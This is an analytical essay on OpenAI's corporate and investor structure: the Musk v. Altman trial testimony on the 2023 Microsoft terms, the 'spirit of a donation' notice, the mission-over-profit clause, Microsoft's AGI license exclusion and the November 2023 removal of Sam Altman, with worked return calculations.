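In testimony on May 7, 2026, Schizer argued that the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023, and again in the 2025 recapitalization, without properly evaluating what it got in return (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he estimated his fees so far at $300,000 to $375,000. He assumed in his answers that Molo would prove certain facts about OpenAI, so his testimony is not independent evidence that the board neglected its duty.

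In one argument, Schizer compared Microsoft's capped claim with the nonprofit's. The nonprofit had transferred assets then valued at $60.8 million to the company, and its target was $6.08 billion, about 2.2 percent of the $275 billion. Microsoft's target was 15 times as large. Luciano-Adams reported that Schizer doubted whether Microsoft's contribution was that much more important.

OpenAI valued the nonprofit's assets at $60.8 million in 2019, and Microsoft's $13 billion was more than 200 times that. The nonprofit's returns were capped at 100 times, the same as the first-round investors', while Microsoft's were capped at about seven times. Wetter testified that Microsoft supplied more than 90 percent of the initial investment in OpenAI, yet it held only a third of the capped claims by value. Schizer's comparison works only if the $60.8 million was far too low, which is possible because the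 assets included the early work of a laboratory that later became extremely valuable. But a complaint about a low appraisal in 2019 would concern the original deal, not the 2023 terms.

His argument about the residual interest is stronger. He pointed out that the annual increases would reduce what was left for the nonprofit. According to documents that Musk's lawyers went through in the deposition of a witness named Robert Wu, the nonprofit got both its capped claim and the residual interest in return for the assets it contributed (Lopatto and Field, 2026). By agreeing to the increase, the board gave up part of what the charity had received for those assets.

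Nadella answered that Microsoft might have lost everything. When Molo remarked that $92 billion was "not bad", Nadella told him to write down "zero" and "negative" as possible outcomes too. He said Microsoft had spent heavily beyond the $13 billion and diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. He called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself.

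This is a good defense of the $92 billion but a weaker one of the yearly increase. If Microsoft had a one-in-three chance of receiving the full sum after ten years and otherwise got nothing, its expected return on the capped claim was about 9 percent a year, which is modest. The probability is invented, but in January 2023 it would not have seemed too pessimistic for a company with about $30 million in annual revenue. At the same odds, eight increases over those ten years would have raised the target to almost $400 billion and the expected return to about 26 percent a year, assuming OpenAI could pay.

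Nadella said openly that he was responsible to Microsoft's shareholders and that the company had negotiated the best deal it could get. The nonprofit's directors were responsible for asking what the increase might cost the charity, and whether Microsoft would have invested with a 10 percent increase or none. The risk to Microsoft does not show whether they did their job.

OpenAI called its own experts on May 13. John Coates, a professor at Harvard Law School, testified that Schizer was repeatedly wrong, that the nonprofit had not been treated unfairly, and that some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis (Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The last criticism seems fair, judging by the reported testimony. Schizer gave the size of the claims, but to show that the nonprofit had made a bad bargain, he would also have needed to estimate the residual interest's value before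 and after the increase and compare the loss with the value of Microsoft's money. The accounts of Coates's testimony do not include such an estimate either.

Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer, told the jury that 92 of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries, and that most of the charities he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit had over its own. His testimony helps OpenAI against the charge that the whole arrangement was improper, but it is not relevant to the price of the 2023 deal.

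In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson asked Schizer whether the nonprofit, with a stake worth about $200 billion, was unable to afford any part of its mission. Schizer replied that it could have had more. The nonprofit may have enough money for its mission and still have less than it could have had. It received that stake as stock in 2025, after the 2023 terms had changed the value of its old rights, so the stake's present size is not evidence of whether the earlier bargain was a good one.

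An estimate in early 2023 of what the increase would cost the charity would have depended mostly on how likely OpenAI was to earn more than $275 billion for its investors. That was over nine times the company's valuation at the time. A director who thought such profits very improbable could reasonably have traded some of them for $10 billion OpenAI needed immediately. The trade would have been harder to justify for a director who believed OpenAI's own 2019 forecast of what success would be worth, because on that forecast the increase could cost the charity hundreds of billions of dollars.

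## The warning to treat an investment as a donation

OpenAI's investors held a claim that grew by 20 percent a year, but they had agreed in writing that the company might never pay it. The warning was in a purple box at the top of their paperwork. *OpenAI's Fault Lines* (Collins-Burke, 2025) quotes the box's opening lines from an operating agreement that names OpenAI Global, LLC. OpenAI formed that company in December 2022, so this version of the agreement can be no older than that. But the draft terms that Altman sent Musk in August 2018 already had the line about donations at the top.

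### The notice, clause by clause

OpenAI began by warning that the investment was high-risk and that investors could lose their capital and see no return. Companies that sell shares privately nearly always give the same warning, however sound the business, because a buyer who loses everything might otherwise sue them for hiding the risk. Collins-Burke calls the notice an "abnormal warning" and argues that a typical corporation would be unlikely to discourage investors from expecting returns. This argument is wrong about the two opening lines, which an experienced investor would have skimmed.

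OpenAI advised investors that it would be wise to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". This advice was about attitude and did not take away any of their rights.

OpenAI's reason was that nobody could easily predict "what role money will play" once AGI existed. If machines made most goods very cheap, a payout of $5 billion might buy little that its owner could not have had anyway. But if AI did most of the work, wages might collapse, and people with capital might be the only ones with much income. OpenAI's wording covers both cases. Investors were most likely to collect their full cap if AGI arrived, which is also when the value of the money would be hardest to predict.

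The warning can also be read as a sales pitch. Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, cited an economist's estimate that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion worldwide. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI moves to complete potentially the largest theft* quotes Lovely's argument that if such numbers were a fantasy, OpenAI had done much to create it by writing lines like this warning.

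After a clause ranking the mission above profit, OpenAI stated that the company might never make a profit and was "under no obligation to do so". Loss-making technology companies often warn that they may never become profitable, but it is unusual to disclaim any obligation to make a profit. Although directors of an ordinary corporation have wide discretion over how to pursue profit, they cannot normally announce that they need not try. In 2010, a Delaware court ruled against the founders of the website Craigslist partly because they had openly put other aims ahead of their stockholders' financial interests.

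Finally, the company could reinvest any or all of its cash in research and related expenses without owing investors anything. Companies also commonly keep their cash instead of paying it out. Amazon paid no dividend in more than 25 years as a listed company, and its stockholders did very well because the money stayed in a company they owned and they could sell their shares whenever they liked. Investors with a capped claim get much less compensation for waiting.

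### A rich company that pays nothing

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a venture fund puts $100 million into a capped-profit company under a 6-times cap. The fund can receive at most $600 million, which is 1 percent of all the capped claims. The company has no free cash (cash left after costs) for four years, then $10 billion of it every year.

If the board distributes the cash in proportion to the claims, the fund receives $100 million a year from the fifth year to the tenth, when it reaches its cap. That is a return of about 28 percent a year. If the board puts the cash into research instead, the company spends $60 billion over the same six years and the fund receives nothing. The company can continue this indefinitely without breaking any promise.

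The fund cannot. Venture funds usually have to return money to their own backers within about ten years, perhaps with an extension of a year or two. Unless the backers will accept the claim itself, the manager has to sell it. A buyer would pay roughly

price = *p* × *T* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

where *T* is the unpaid target, *t* the number of years until payment, *r* the yearly return the buyer wants and *p* the probability that the company pays at all. The table assumes a buyer who wants 20 percent a year and is certain of payment, with no yearly increase in the target.

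| When the buyer expects payment | Price of the claim in year ten | Fund's return over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| At once | $600 million | 20 percent a year |
| 5 years later | $241 million | 9 percent a year |
| 10 years later | $97 million | Slightly below zero |
| 15 years later | $39 million | A loss of 9 percent a year |
| Never | Nothing | Total loss |

Each price halves if the buyer sees an even chance of being paid. At those odds, a fund whose buyer expected payment in five years would sell its stake for about $120 million. The fund would have made 1.2 times its money in a decade, even though the company had $10 billion a year to spare.

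A stockholder in the same company would be better off. If the research was worth what it cost, it added $60 billion to the company's value, and the stockholder owns a share of that. The research may make the fund's claim safer, because a stronger company can more easily pay it, but the claim still cannot exceed $600 million.

The 20 percent yearly increase in the profit cap would have compensated investors who had that term for delayed payment, but only if the company eventually paid. Each increase would also have raised the amount the board could put off paying.

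OpenAI's board would have had a strong reason to reinvest profits rather than distribute them. While the capped claims were unpaid, nearly every dollar distributed would have gone to Microsoft, other investors and employees, whereas a dollar spent on research could go entirely to the mission. But the nonprofit could not collect its residual interest until the company had paid those claims, and OpenAI kept having to raise money from people who would notice if earlier investors got nothing. The need for new money probably protected investors better, but it would have been weakest in the case that worried them most, in which OpenAI became rich enough to fund itself. OpenAI had not made a profit by the time it exchanged the claims for stock, so its board never had to choose between paying investors and reinvesting.

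### What the notice did for OpenAI in law

The notice documented that OpenAI had disclosed the risks, which would have helped it defend against a claim by a disappointed investor. To prove fraud in California, for example, an investor has to show reasonable reliance on a false statement. An investor who claimed that Altman had promised large profits in conversation would have had to explain why they believed him after signing a document to the contrary. The reinvestment clause would similarly have weakened a claim for breach of contract, since investors had agreed that OpenAI did not have to make payouts.

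The general warning about risk would not have protected OpenAI if it had lied about its revenue. Under Delaware law, the parties to such agreements also have an implied duty of good faith that they cannot waive.

The clauses also helped protect the nonprofit's tax status. A US charity can own a business alongside private investors, but the IRS can withdraw its exemption if it operates for private benefit more than incidentally. If the nonprofit had promised to maximize investors' profits, it would have struggled to argue that those profits were only a by-product of its charitable work.

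OpenAI apparently did not think careful wording had settled the problem. In February 2022 Altman told Microsoft of plans to restructure the company, and one objective was to remove the nonprofit from formal control to "mitigate private benefit risk". Judge Gonzalez Rogers described these plans in a January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw).

Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, explains that a charity's stated purpose is a binding commitment to the public. To change it, the charity generally has to show that the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. This limited what late-stage investors could negotiate. A large investor could push for a higher multiple or an earlier place in the order of payment, but OpenAI had much less freedom to promise that a company controlled by a charity would pursue profit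 for its own sake.

### Why it was still an investment

Despite the warning, the money was still an investment. Investors had an enforceable right to their share of whatever the company distributed, and the nonprofit could not take its residual interest ahead of them. In its April 2025 filing against Musk, OpenAI said its founders had wanted a structure that would allow supporters "not just to donate, but to invest".

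Donors and early investors provided almost the same amount. In its October 2025 motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) said it received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020. The five investors in the trial exhibit put in $133 million and could have received up to $13.3 billion, while the donors could receive nothing. Musk gave about $38 million, much of it through funds that let a donor take an immediate tax deduction in return for giving up control of the money. If he had invested that sum in the first round, he could have received up to $3.8 billion but could not have taken a charitable deduction.

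### How seriously investors took it

Chan Loui writes that OpenAI made its terms "crystal clear" to investors and still attracted an estimated $20 billion or more. The warning may have deterred others, who would not appear in that total.

Those who did invest acted as if they had a chance of profit. Microsoft secured the right to as much as $20 billion on its first $1 billion, according to the ruling on FindLaw. Many investors also could not have made a donation. A university has to invest its endowment prudently, and a venture fund manager has no authority to give clients' money away, so the University of Michigan and the venture funds must have read the warning as an unusually blunt description of the risk. Among the early investors, Hoffman's charitable foundation could most easily have treated its investment as a donation, since it exists to give money away.

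Khosla's apologetic letter to his own backers suggests that he took the chance of total loss seriously, though the warning about that risk is the ordinary part of the notice. The trial coverage does not quote him, Hoffman or any investor's lawyer on the donation clause. It does quote Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money and reviewed the draft terms, although Musk never invested. Birchall wrote to Shivon Zilis, a Musk employee on OpenAI's board, that this was a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". He thought it would be hard to tell a story in which investors were not "very focused on ROI" (return on investment). The Verge published the email in the same live feed as Lawler's *Here's how Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima ended up* (2026).

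Birchall testified that he had thought "a for-profit asking for donations wasn't realistic", according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*. He worked for OpenAI's opponent, but he wrote the email years before the lawsuit. One would expect a professional to look past the donation language to the financial terms, as he did. Still, this is only one person's reaction to a draft for an early round at a very low valuation. A fund considering a much larger sum in 2024 might have studied the reinvestment clause more carefully.

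### How OpenAI used the notice against Musk

In court, OpenAI used the notice mainly as evidence of what Musk had known. It argued that he had sued too late, and pointed to the draft terms of August 2018 and the draft announcement that Altman sent him in March 2019. In the email with the announcement, Altman told Musk that Hoffman and Khosla had led the first round and that "all investors are clear that they should never expect a profit". Musk's lawyers cited the same email as an example of OpenAI not being open about its plans. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found enough disagreement over what Musk knew, and when, to send the question to trial.

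OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, questioned Musk about the 2018 document, which was apparently only four pages long. "I didn't read the whole document," Musk said, according to The Verge's *Did Musk even read the OpenAI term sheet* (2026). He testified that he had read the headline about donations but not the fine print. The Mendocino Voice reported that Savitt suggested this differed from Musk's earlier sworn testimony about what he had read.

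Molo, Musk's lawyer, tried to use the notice in Musk's favor. He showed the jury Altman's email, which told the reader to "see purple box below", and Musk replied that he had assumed Altman meant what he said. By this account, the notice had reassured Musk that OpenAI was still fundamentally a charity.

OpenAI had the stronger argument in this exchange, because anyone who read four pages of terms for selling capped returns would have known that it planned a for-profit arm. But Altman went further than the notice when he summarized it as telling investors never to expect a profit. The notice warned that they might never see one. In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI described the subsidiary as giving investors "the opportunity to make a return".

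The jury's finding that Musk sued too late fits OpenAI's argument, although jurors had other evidence of what he knew, including his public complaint in 2020 that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* explains that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust. Because Musk sued as a donor, the court also did not have to decide whether the notice would have defeated a claim by an investor seeking payment.

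## The nonprofit's right to put its mission before profit

In the purple notice, OpenAI also stated that the company's duty to the nonprofit's mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". This statement mattered more in law than the advice about donations. It meant that investors had agreed in advance to any decision by the nonprofit that served the mission, even one that cost them a great deal of money.

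As an extreme example, OpenAI said in its 2019 announcement that it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values, to avoid a race that left too little time for safety, even if investors then received "reduced or zero payouts". In its charter, a published statement of principles, OpenAI similarly promises that if a project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. If the directors of an ordinary startup did that, their investors would probably sue them.

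### What the board could do

The nonprofit's board ran the business through OpenAI GP, the managing entity that the nonprofit wholly owned. This power to manage directly gave the nonprofit more control than a majority stockholder has in an ordinary corporation, where stockholders elect the directors and vote on mergers but the directors manage the company. In a May 2025 follow-up to *Not for Private Gain*, Hedley and four co-signers quote the Delaware Supreme Court's remark that stockholders' control is "often latent and indirect in form".

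The board could hold back a finished model, restrict who used it or turn down a profitable contract. It could choose the chief executive and dismiss him, as it did in November 2023. It could also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and that decision would have ended part of what Microsoft had paid for.

OpenAI had not published the full operating agreement when Hedley and his co-signers wrote, so they could not list the board's exact powers. A related public contract, Aestas, LLC (2023), is the agreement for the company that held interests on behalf of employees. It contains the same mission clause and names OpenAI GP as manager. Altman signed it for the manager and, under a power of attorney, for the members.

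### The legal basis

Directors of a charity owe their duties to its purpose. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a case that *Not for Private Gain* relies on heavily, the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. An action that clearly threatens those goals is beyond the charity's powers. Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, explained in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (Beaty, 2024) that the charitable purpose must always come first when the two sides of a venture between a nonprofit and a for-profit conflict. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could take OpenAI's directors to court if they failed to put that purpose first.

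That left the question of what the company's managers owed investors. People who manage a business normally owe it and its owners fiduciary duties of loyalty and reasonable care. If OpenAI's managers had owed investors those duties in full, the duties could have conflicted with safety whenever safety was expensive.

Delaware law let OpenAI avoid the conflict by contract. Under section 18-1101 of the state's Limited Liability Company Act (reproduced by FindLaw), the parties to an LLC agreement may expand, restrict or eliminate fiduciary duties. They can even rely on the contract alone, as the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2020) explains. Limited partnerships, the form OpenAI's for-profit arm first took, have the same freedom, according to Securities Law Blog's *Contracting Away Fiduciary Obligations In Delaware LLCs And Limited Partnerships* (2009). In both forms, the contract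 cannot eliminate the duty of good faith.

OpenAI used this freedom to give the company the same overriding duty as the charity. The directors of the company's successor, OpenAI Group PBC, must instead balance the mission against stockholders' interests. However, Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that they may consider only the mission in safety and security decisions.

The clause probably didn't remove every duty to investors. Delaware courts require "plain and unambiguous" wording before they accept that an agreement has eliminated fiduciary duties, according to Morris James' *Chancery Addresses Whether LLC Agreement Modified or Eliminated Fiduciary Duties*. OpenAI's clause ranks the mission above profit, which is narrower than eliminating those duties. If the board had delayed a model for a year because it thought the model was dangerous, an investor who sued over the lost profit would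 have had almost no chance. But if the board had delayed the model to help a company that one director partly owned, the mission would have been a poor defense, and the investor might well have had a case unless another provision ruled it out.

### What investors went without

Late-stage investors are used to having some protection against directors they disagree with. In OpenAI they lacked most of the usual ones:

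- They had no vote in choosing the nonprofit's directors.
- They could not remove a director. Stockholders can normally vote out a board whose decisions they think are bad, as Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, pointed out.
- They had no right to a board seat. Confino named Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and Tiger Global among the venture firms with no say in OpenAI's decisions.
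- They had no claim against the board for failing to maximize profit.

Investors could not easily sell their interests either. Under the Aestas agreement, a member needed the company's consent to transfer an interest. When OpenAI GP organized a sale, it set the price, chose the buyers and decided the number of units that holders could sell. If the company did not admit a buyer as a member, the buyer got the economic rights but could not vote or inspect the books, and the company could buy out the interest at fair market value at any time. Direct investors in OpenAI Global may have negotiated better terms.

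Investors had some leverage. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* described how Microsoft used its veto in 2025 to hold up OpenAI's restructuring. Confino noted that investors could refuse to provide more money and that Microsoft could withhold computing power. But a veto can only block a change that needs approval, so it would not have helped an investor who wanted the board to release a product sooner. Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft's agreement gave it rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control of the company, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026).

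The rules on directors' finances further separated the board's interests from those of investors. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that a majority of the board was independent and that independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. An independent director who blocked a lucrative product would therefore lose no money by doing so, unlike a startup director who owns stock.

These rules also made the board's decisions easier to defend. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who specializes in nonprofits, told Beaty that regulators often defer to a charity's directors if none of them stands to gain from the decision. There is also a good argument that someone with $10 million at stake is the wrong person to judge whether a model is too dangerous to sell.

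### The exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's license

When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. The software developer Simon Willison collected this and later versions of OpenAI's wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). By 2023, OpenAI's website stated that the nonprofit's board would determine when the company had reached AGI, and that its intellectual property licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft did not cover such a system, as CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* reported.

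OpenAI's own wording excluded only the AGI system from Microsoft's license, which would have left Microsoft with the earlier models, though press accounts often gave the impression that it would lose the whole license. Keeping the earlier models might not have helped Microsoft much, because customers with access to a system that could do most human work would have had little use for them.

OpenAI's definition of AGI depends on outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, but it includes no test. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that by 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, was suggesting that AGI was within sight, while Microsoft's, Nadella, thought the real test would be 10 percent annual growth in the world economy. OpenAI's board, which owed Microsoft no duty to protect its profits, would have decided whether AGI had been reached. Some Microsoft executives had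 considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" in 2019, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Futurism, but Microsoft agreed to it because the company was so far behind in AI.

### How Microsoft reduced the risk

The agreement for Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 gave it a more definite test by adding a category called "Sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if the board determined that OpenAI's technology could generate the maximum profits that investors could receive, which for Microsoft meant $92 billion. OpenAI did not have to earn the money first, but Microsoft had to approve the method for determining whether it could. Willison cites a slightly different version, also from The Information, in which the threshold was about $100 billion for OpenAI's earliest investors together, including Microsoft.

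It is also unclear whether the financial test replaced the board's judgment or was added to it. In Willison's version, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had that earning power. The Decoder described an expansion of the original clause, which could have let the board use the old definition as well. If the board could have ignored the test, Microsoft's right to approve the method would have been worth little.

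The threshold also became harder to meet over time, because it depended on what investors could receive, which rose by 20 percent a year. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's figure was already above $92 billion. The annual increase thus gave Microsoft both a larger claim on OpenAI's profits and a longer wait before it could lose its license.

In October 2025 the companies took the final decision on whether AGI had been reached away from the board. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and cover models developed after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. In April 2026 the companies removed most of what remained of the AGI clause. Under OpenAI's *Next phase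 of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft has a nonexclusive license through 2032, and OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead, which seems right.

| Agreement | Who judged whether OpenAI had reached AGI | What Microsoft stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The nonprofit's board | Any right to the AGI system |
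| 2023 | The board, using a method that Microsoft approved for "Sufficient AGI" | Its exclusive rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with verification by an expert panel | Exclusivity, its share of revenue and its rights to research methods |
| April 2026 | Nobody, for the license or the revenue share | Apparently nothing |

### Why the risk was hard to price

Suppose a license earns its holder $1 billion a year for seven years, about as long as Microsoft's had left to run in early 2023. Each year there is a chance *q* that the board declares AGI and the income stops for good. If the holder wants a return of 10 percent a year, the license is worth

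value = sum over years *n* = 1 to 7 of $1 billion × ((1 − *q*) / 1.1)ⁿ

| Yearly chance that the income stops | Value of the license |
|---|---|
| None | $4.9 billion |
| 5 percent | $4.1 billion |
| 10 percent | $3.4 billion |
| 20 percent | $2.4 billion |

The numbers are invented, but an analyst in 2023 could have defended any of these probabilities, and the highest halves the value of the license. Insurers can price events they cannot control, such as hurricanes, because they have records of earlier ones. The analyst would have had few precedents to use, because no board had ever declared AGI and few had ever turned down billions of dollars on principle.

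A venture fund had a claim on OpenAI's profits but, unlike Microsoft, no license to lose. It might even have gained if OpenAI had stopped sharing its best system with Microsoft. But Altman told the Senate that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and *Not for Private Gain* suggests that the nonprofit could have offered subsidized access to it or even handed control to a government body. Either choice might have left little profit to distribute. Investors who backed OpenAI because they expected it to build AGI were therefore least certain of being paid if it did.

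There is some evidence that the exclusion made it harder to raise money. In December 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing removing the clause to unlock future investment, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI aims more investment by removing 'AGI' clause with Microsoft*. OpenAI wanted data centers that could each cost at least $100 billion, and Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI considers changing AGI provision to allow further Microsoft investment* noted that the clause could make such sums hard to raise from Microsoft or other large technology companies. But this reporting is mainly about Microsoft, which was negotiating over its own license, so it is much weaker evidence about venture funds.

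### The investors' complaint and the reply

Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino that it was unusual for people who supply so much capital to have no say in how a company uses it. OpenAI later made a similar complaint about its own structure, saying that its directors could not "directly consider the interests" of the people who financed its work.

Hedley and colleagues reply in *Not for Private Gain* that the board was already free to consider investors' interests whenever this helped the mission. For instance, it could pay investors well because it would need their money again. But it could not favor them at the mission's expense. Hedley and colleagues are right about the law, and OpenAI's description of its own position was misleading. But their reply would not have satisfied most late-stage investors, who wanted some protection when their interests conflicted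 with the mission.

The columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison quotes, joked in 2023 about OpenAI's board someday sending investors a check for their capped return, saying goodbye and going back to serving humanity. The actual terms were harsher because they did not require the board to pay investors that return.

The mission clause may have been meant to put some investors off. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, suggests that OpenAI designed the structure to attract people who shared its long-term vision. On this view, OpenAI was better off without a fund that refused to invest because of the clause. This is plausible for the first round, when OpenAI needed only a few wealthy investors who shared that vision. It is less convincing for a company that needed tens of billions of dollars, because such investors may not have had enough money to provide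 it.

### The case for keeping control

Horwitz said in Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* that OpenAI's legal arrangement was "very carefully structured" to protect the nonprofit's ultimate control. She and the signers of *Not for Private Gain* saw the power that troubled investors as the reason the structure existed. The signers included ten former OpenAI employees and the economist Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel Prize for work on contracts.

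Their main argument is that OpenAI's purpose is to make sure AGI benefits humanity, and that controlling a leading AI company puts the nonprofit in a better position to do that than any sum of money would. The nonprofit could not buy such control elsewhere. Under OpenAI's original 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have given up control and funded work in health, education and science. They compare this to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes. The comparison is fair if AGI is anywhere near as important as OpenAI has always said.

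They also reject the argument that OpenAI had to change because its competitors could offer ordinary stock. A charity's purpose is not to win market share, so OpenAI would have had to explain why humanity is better off if OpenAI builds AGI before its rivals do. They think its best answer was its duty to the public, which the plan would have removed. OpenAI could reply that a laboratory without money has no influence over AGI. This is a serious point, but its weight depends on how much investment the mission clause actually deterred.

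A more awkward objection is that the nonprofit's control may have been worth little in practice. Chan Loui speculated to Transformer that the nonprofit might already have lost control, because there was too much outside investment to sustain the model. She suggested that its best option might be to "take the money and run". If directors could not use their powers without losing the staff and the funding, a large endowment might have done more for the mission than control. Hedley and colleagues would presumably respond that this is a reason to strengthen the board, and their letter asks the attorneys general to ensure it has independent directors, its own staff and enough information to resist management.

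### What control was worth

Michael Labriola, a lawyer at Wilson Sonsini who had advised the AI company Stability AI when it raised money, told Transformer that investors would value OpenAI much more highly if the charity gave up control. He gave no figure in the article. If he was right, the price of control was the difference between what investors would pay for OpenAI with the charity in control and what they would pay without it.

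Suppose OpenAI was worth $157 billion under nonprofit control and would have been worth 20 percent more without it. Removing that control would then have added about $31 billion to the company's value. Transformer cited reports that the nonprofit might receive a stake of around $37.5 billion, or 24 percent of the company. With that stake, the nonprofit would have received about $7.5 billion of the increase. Everyone else with a claim on the company would have received almost $24 billion, even though only the nonprofit had given up a right.

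Legal experts disagreed about whether the nonprofit was entitled to compensation for losing control. Horwitz and Chan Loui believed the law required compensation for everything of value it lost, including control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel of the investment firm Hangar Management, saw no legal obligation to pay for control separately from the nonprofit's share of the company.

Labriola's view also weakens the investors' complaint. If nonprofit control lowered the price of a stake in OpenAI, the discount already compensated investors for accepting that control. Removing it later without charging them would compensate them a second time. This doesn't apply to investors who paid more because they expected the nonprofit to give up control, as some may have done in October 2024.

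The $31 billion in the example measures only what the nonprofit's control cost investors. That control could have been worth far more to the public if the board had once used it to stop a dangerous release, or almost nothing if the board would never have dared to stop one.

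## The removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors on the nonprofit's board used its control of OpenAI to dismiss Altman as chief executive. They did not consult Microsoft or any of the venture funds. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

A week before Altman's removal, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had presented OpenAI's structure as a selling point. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, he asked at a conference in Paris whether people would have more confidence in technology from a nonprofit or from a company controlled entirely by one person, a dig at Mark Zuckerberg's Meta.

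### The five days from the investors' side

The four directors were Sutskever, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. On Thursday evening they told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. According to court exhibits that GeekWire examined, Murati warned Nadella and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon on Friday. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO* reported that Thrive Capital, the second-largest investor, also had only minutes' notice before the public announcement.

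The directors' only public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company hours later. Nadella testified in 2026 that a director should have contacted him beforehand because Microsoft was the "largest investor and strategic partner", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He never got a more specific explanation from the board, and he called its handling of the dismissal "amateur city".

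Over the weekend, Microsoft, Thrive and Tiger Global worked together to bring Altman back. They pressed for a new board and were already reviewing possible directors, including Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI board pressed by Microsoft, investors to restore Altman*. Khosla announced that his firm wanted Altman back at OpenAI but would support whatever he did next. Altman told investors that he would want a different board and governance structure if he returned. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had complained to friends that it was ridiculous for major shareholders to have no say. Altman had helped design the structure and had often pointed out that the board could fire him.

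Thrive had some leverage because it had not yet paid for a large purchase. It was leading a sale in which investors would buy employees' interests in OpenAI at a valuation of about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in its final stages when the board removed Altman. Thrive made clear to OpenAI that his departure would affect what Thrive did next.

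On Sunday, talks with the board failed, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight, Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory. This was arguably worse for the venture funds than the dismissal, because they could have invested in a new company run by Altman but not in a department of Microsoft. *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* (Beltran, 2023) quoted a warning by Fortune's editor-in-chief that the funds could see their investment "go to zero". Microsoft's shares rose nearly 2 percent on Monday and closed at a record high.

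By then some investors were taking legal advice. They feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO’s abrupt firing* (Tong, Hu and Godoy). *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) reported that most of the venture funds had bought in through a $300 million sale in April 2023 that valued OpenAI at $29 billion. At the $86 billion valuation, ignoring dilution and the return cap, the interests they bought in that sale would have been worth about $890 million. If OpenAI had collapsed, the buyers would have lost the $300 million they paid and almost $600 million in paper gains.

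### Why a lawsuit looked weak

Investors who think a startup's directors have acted recklessly can normally sue them for breaching their duties to the company. OpenAI's investors had no obvious way to do this, because the directors who dismissed Altman owed their duties to the charity. Minor Myers, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, told Tong and colleagues that nobody was exactly "in the seat of an injured investor". An attorney general would have had little reason to sue the directors to protect a venture fund's returns.

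The investors had a contract with the for-profit company, but it ranked the mission above profit. Paul Weitzel, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, said that OpenAI's use of a limited liability company might further protect the directors. Even if investors found a way to sue, he thought they would have a "weak case", because the law gives companies wide latitude in business decisions, including ones that turn out badly. He pointed out that Apple had once fired Steve Jobs.

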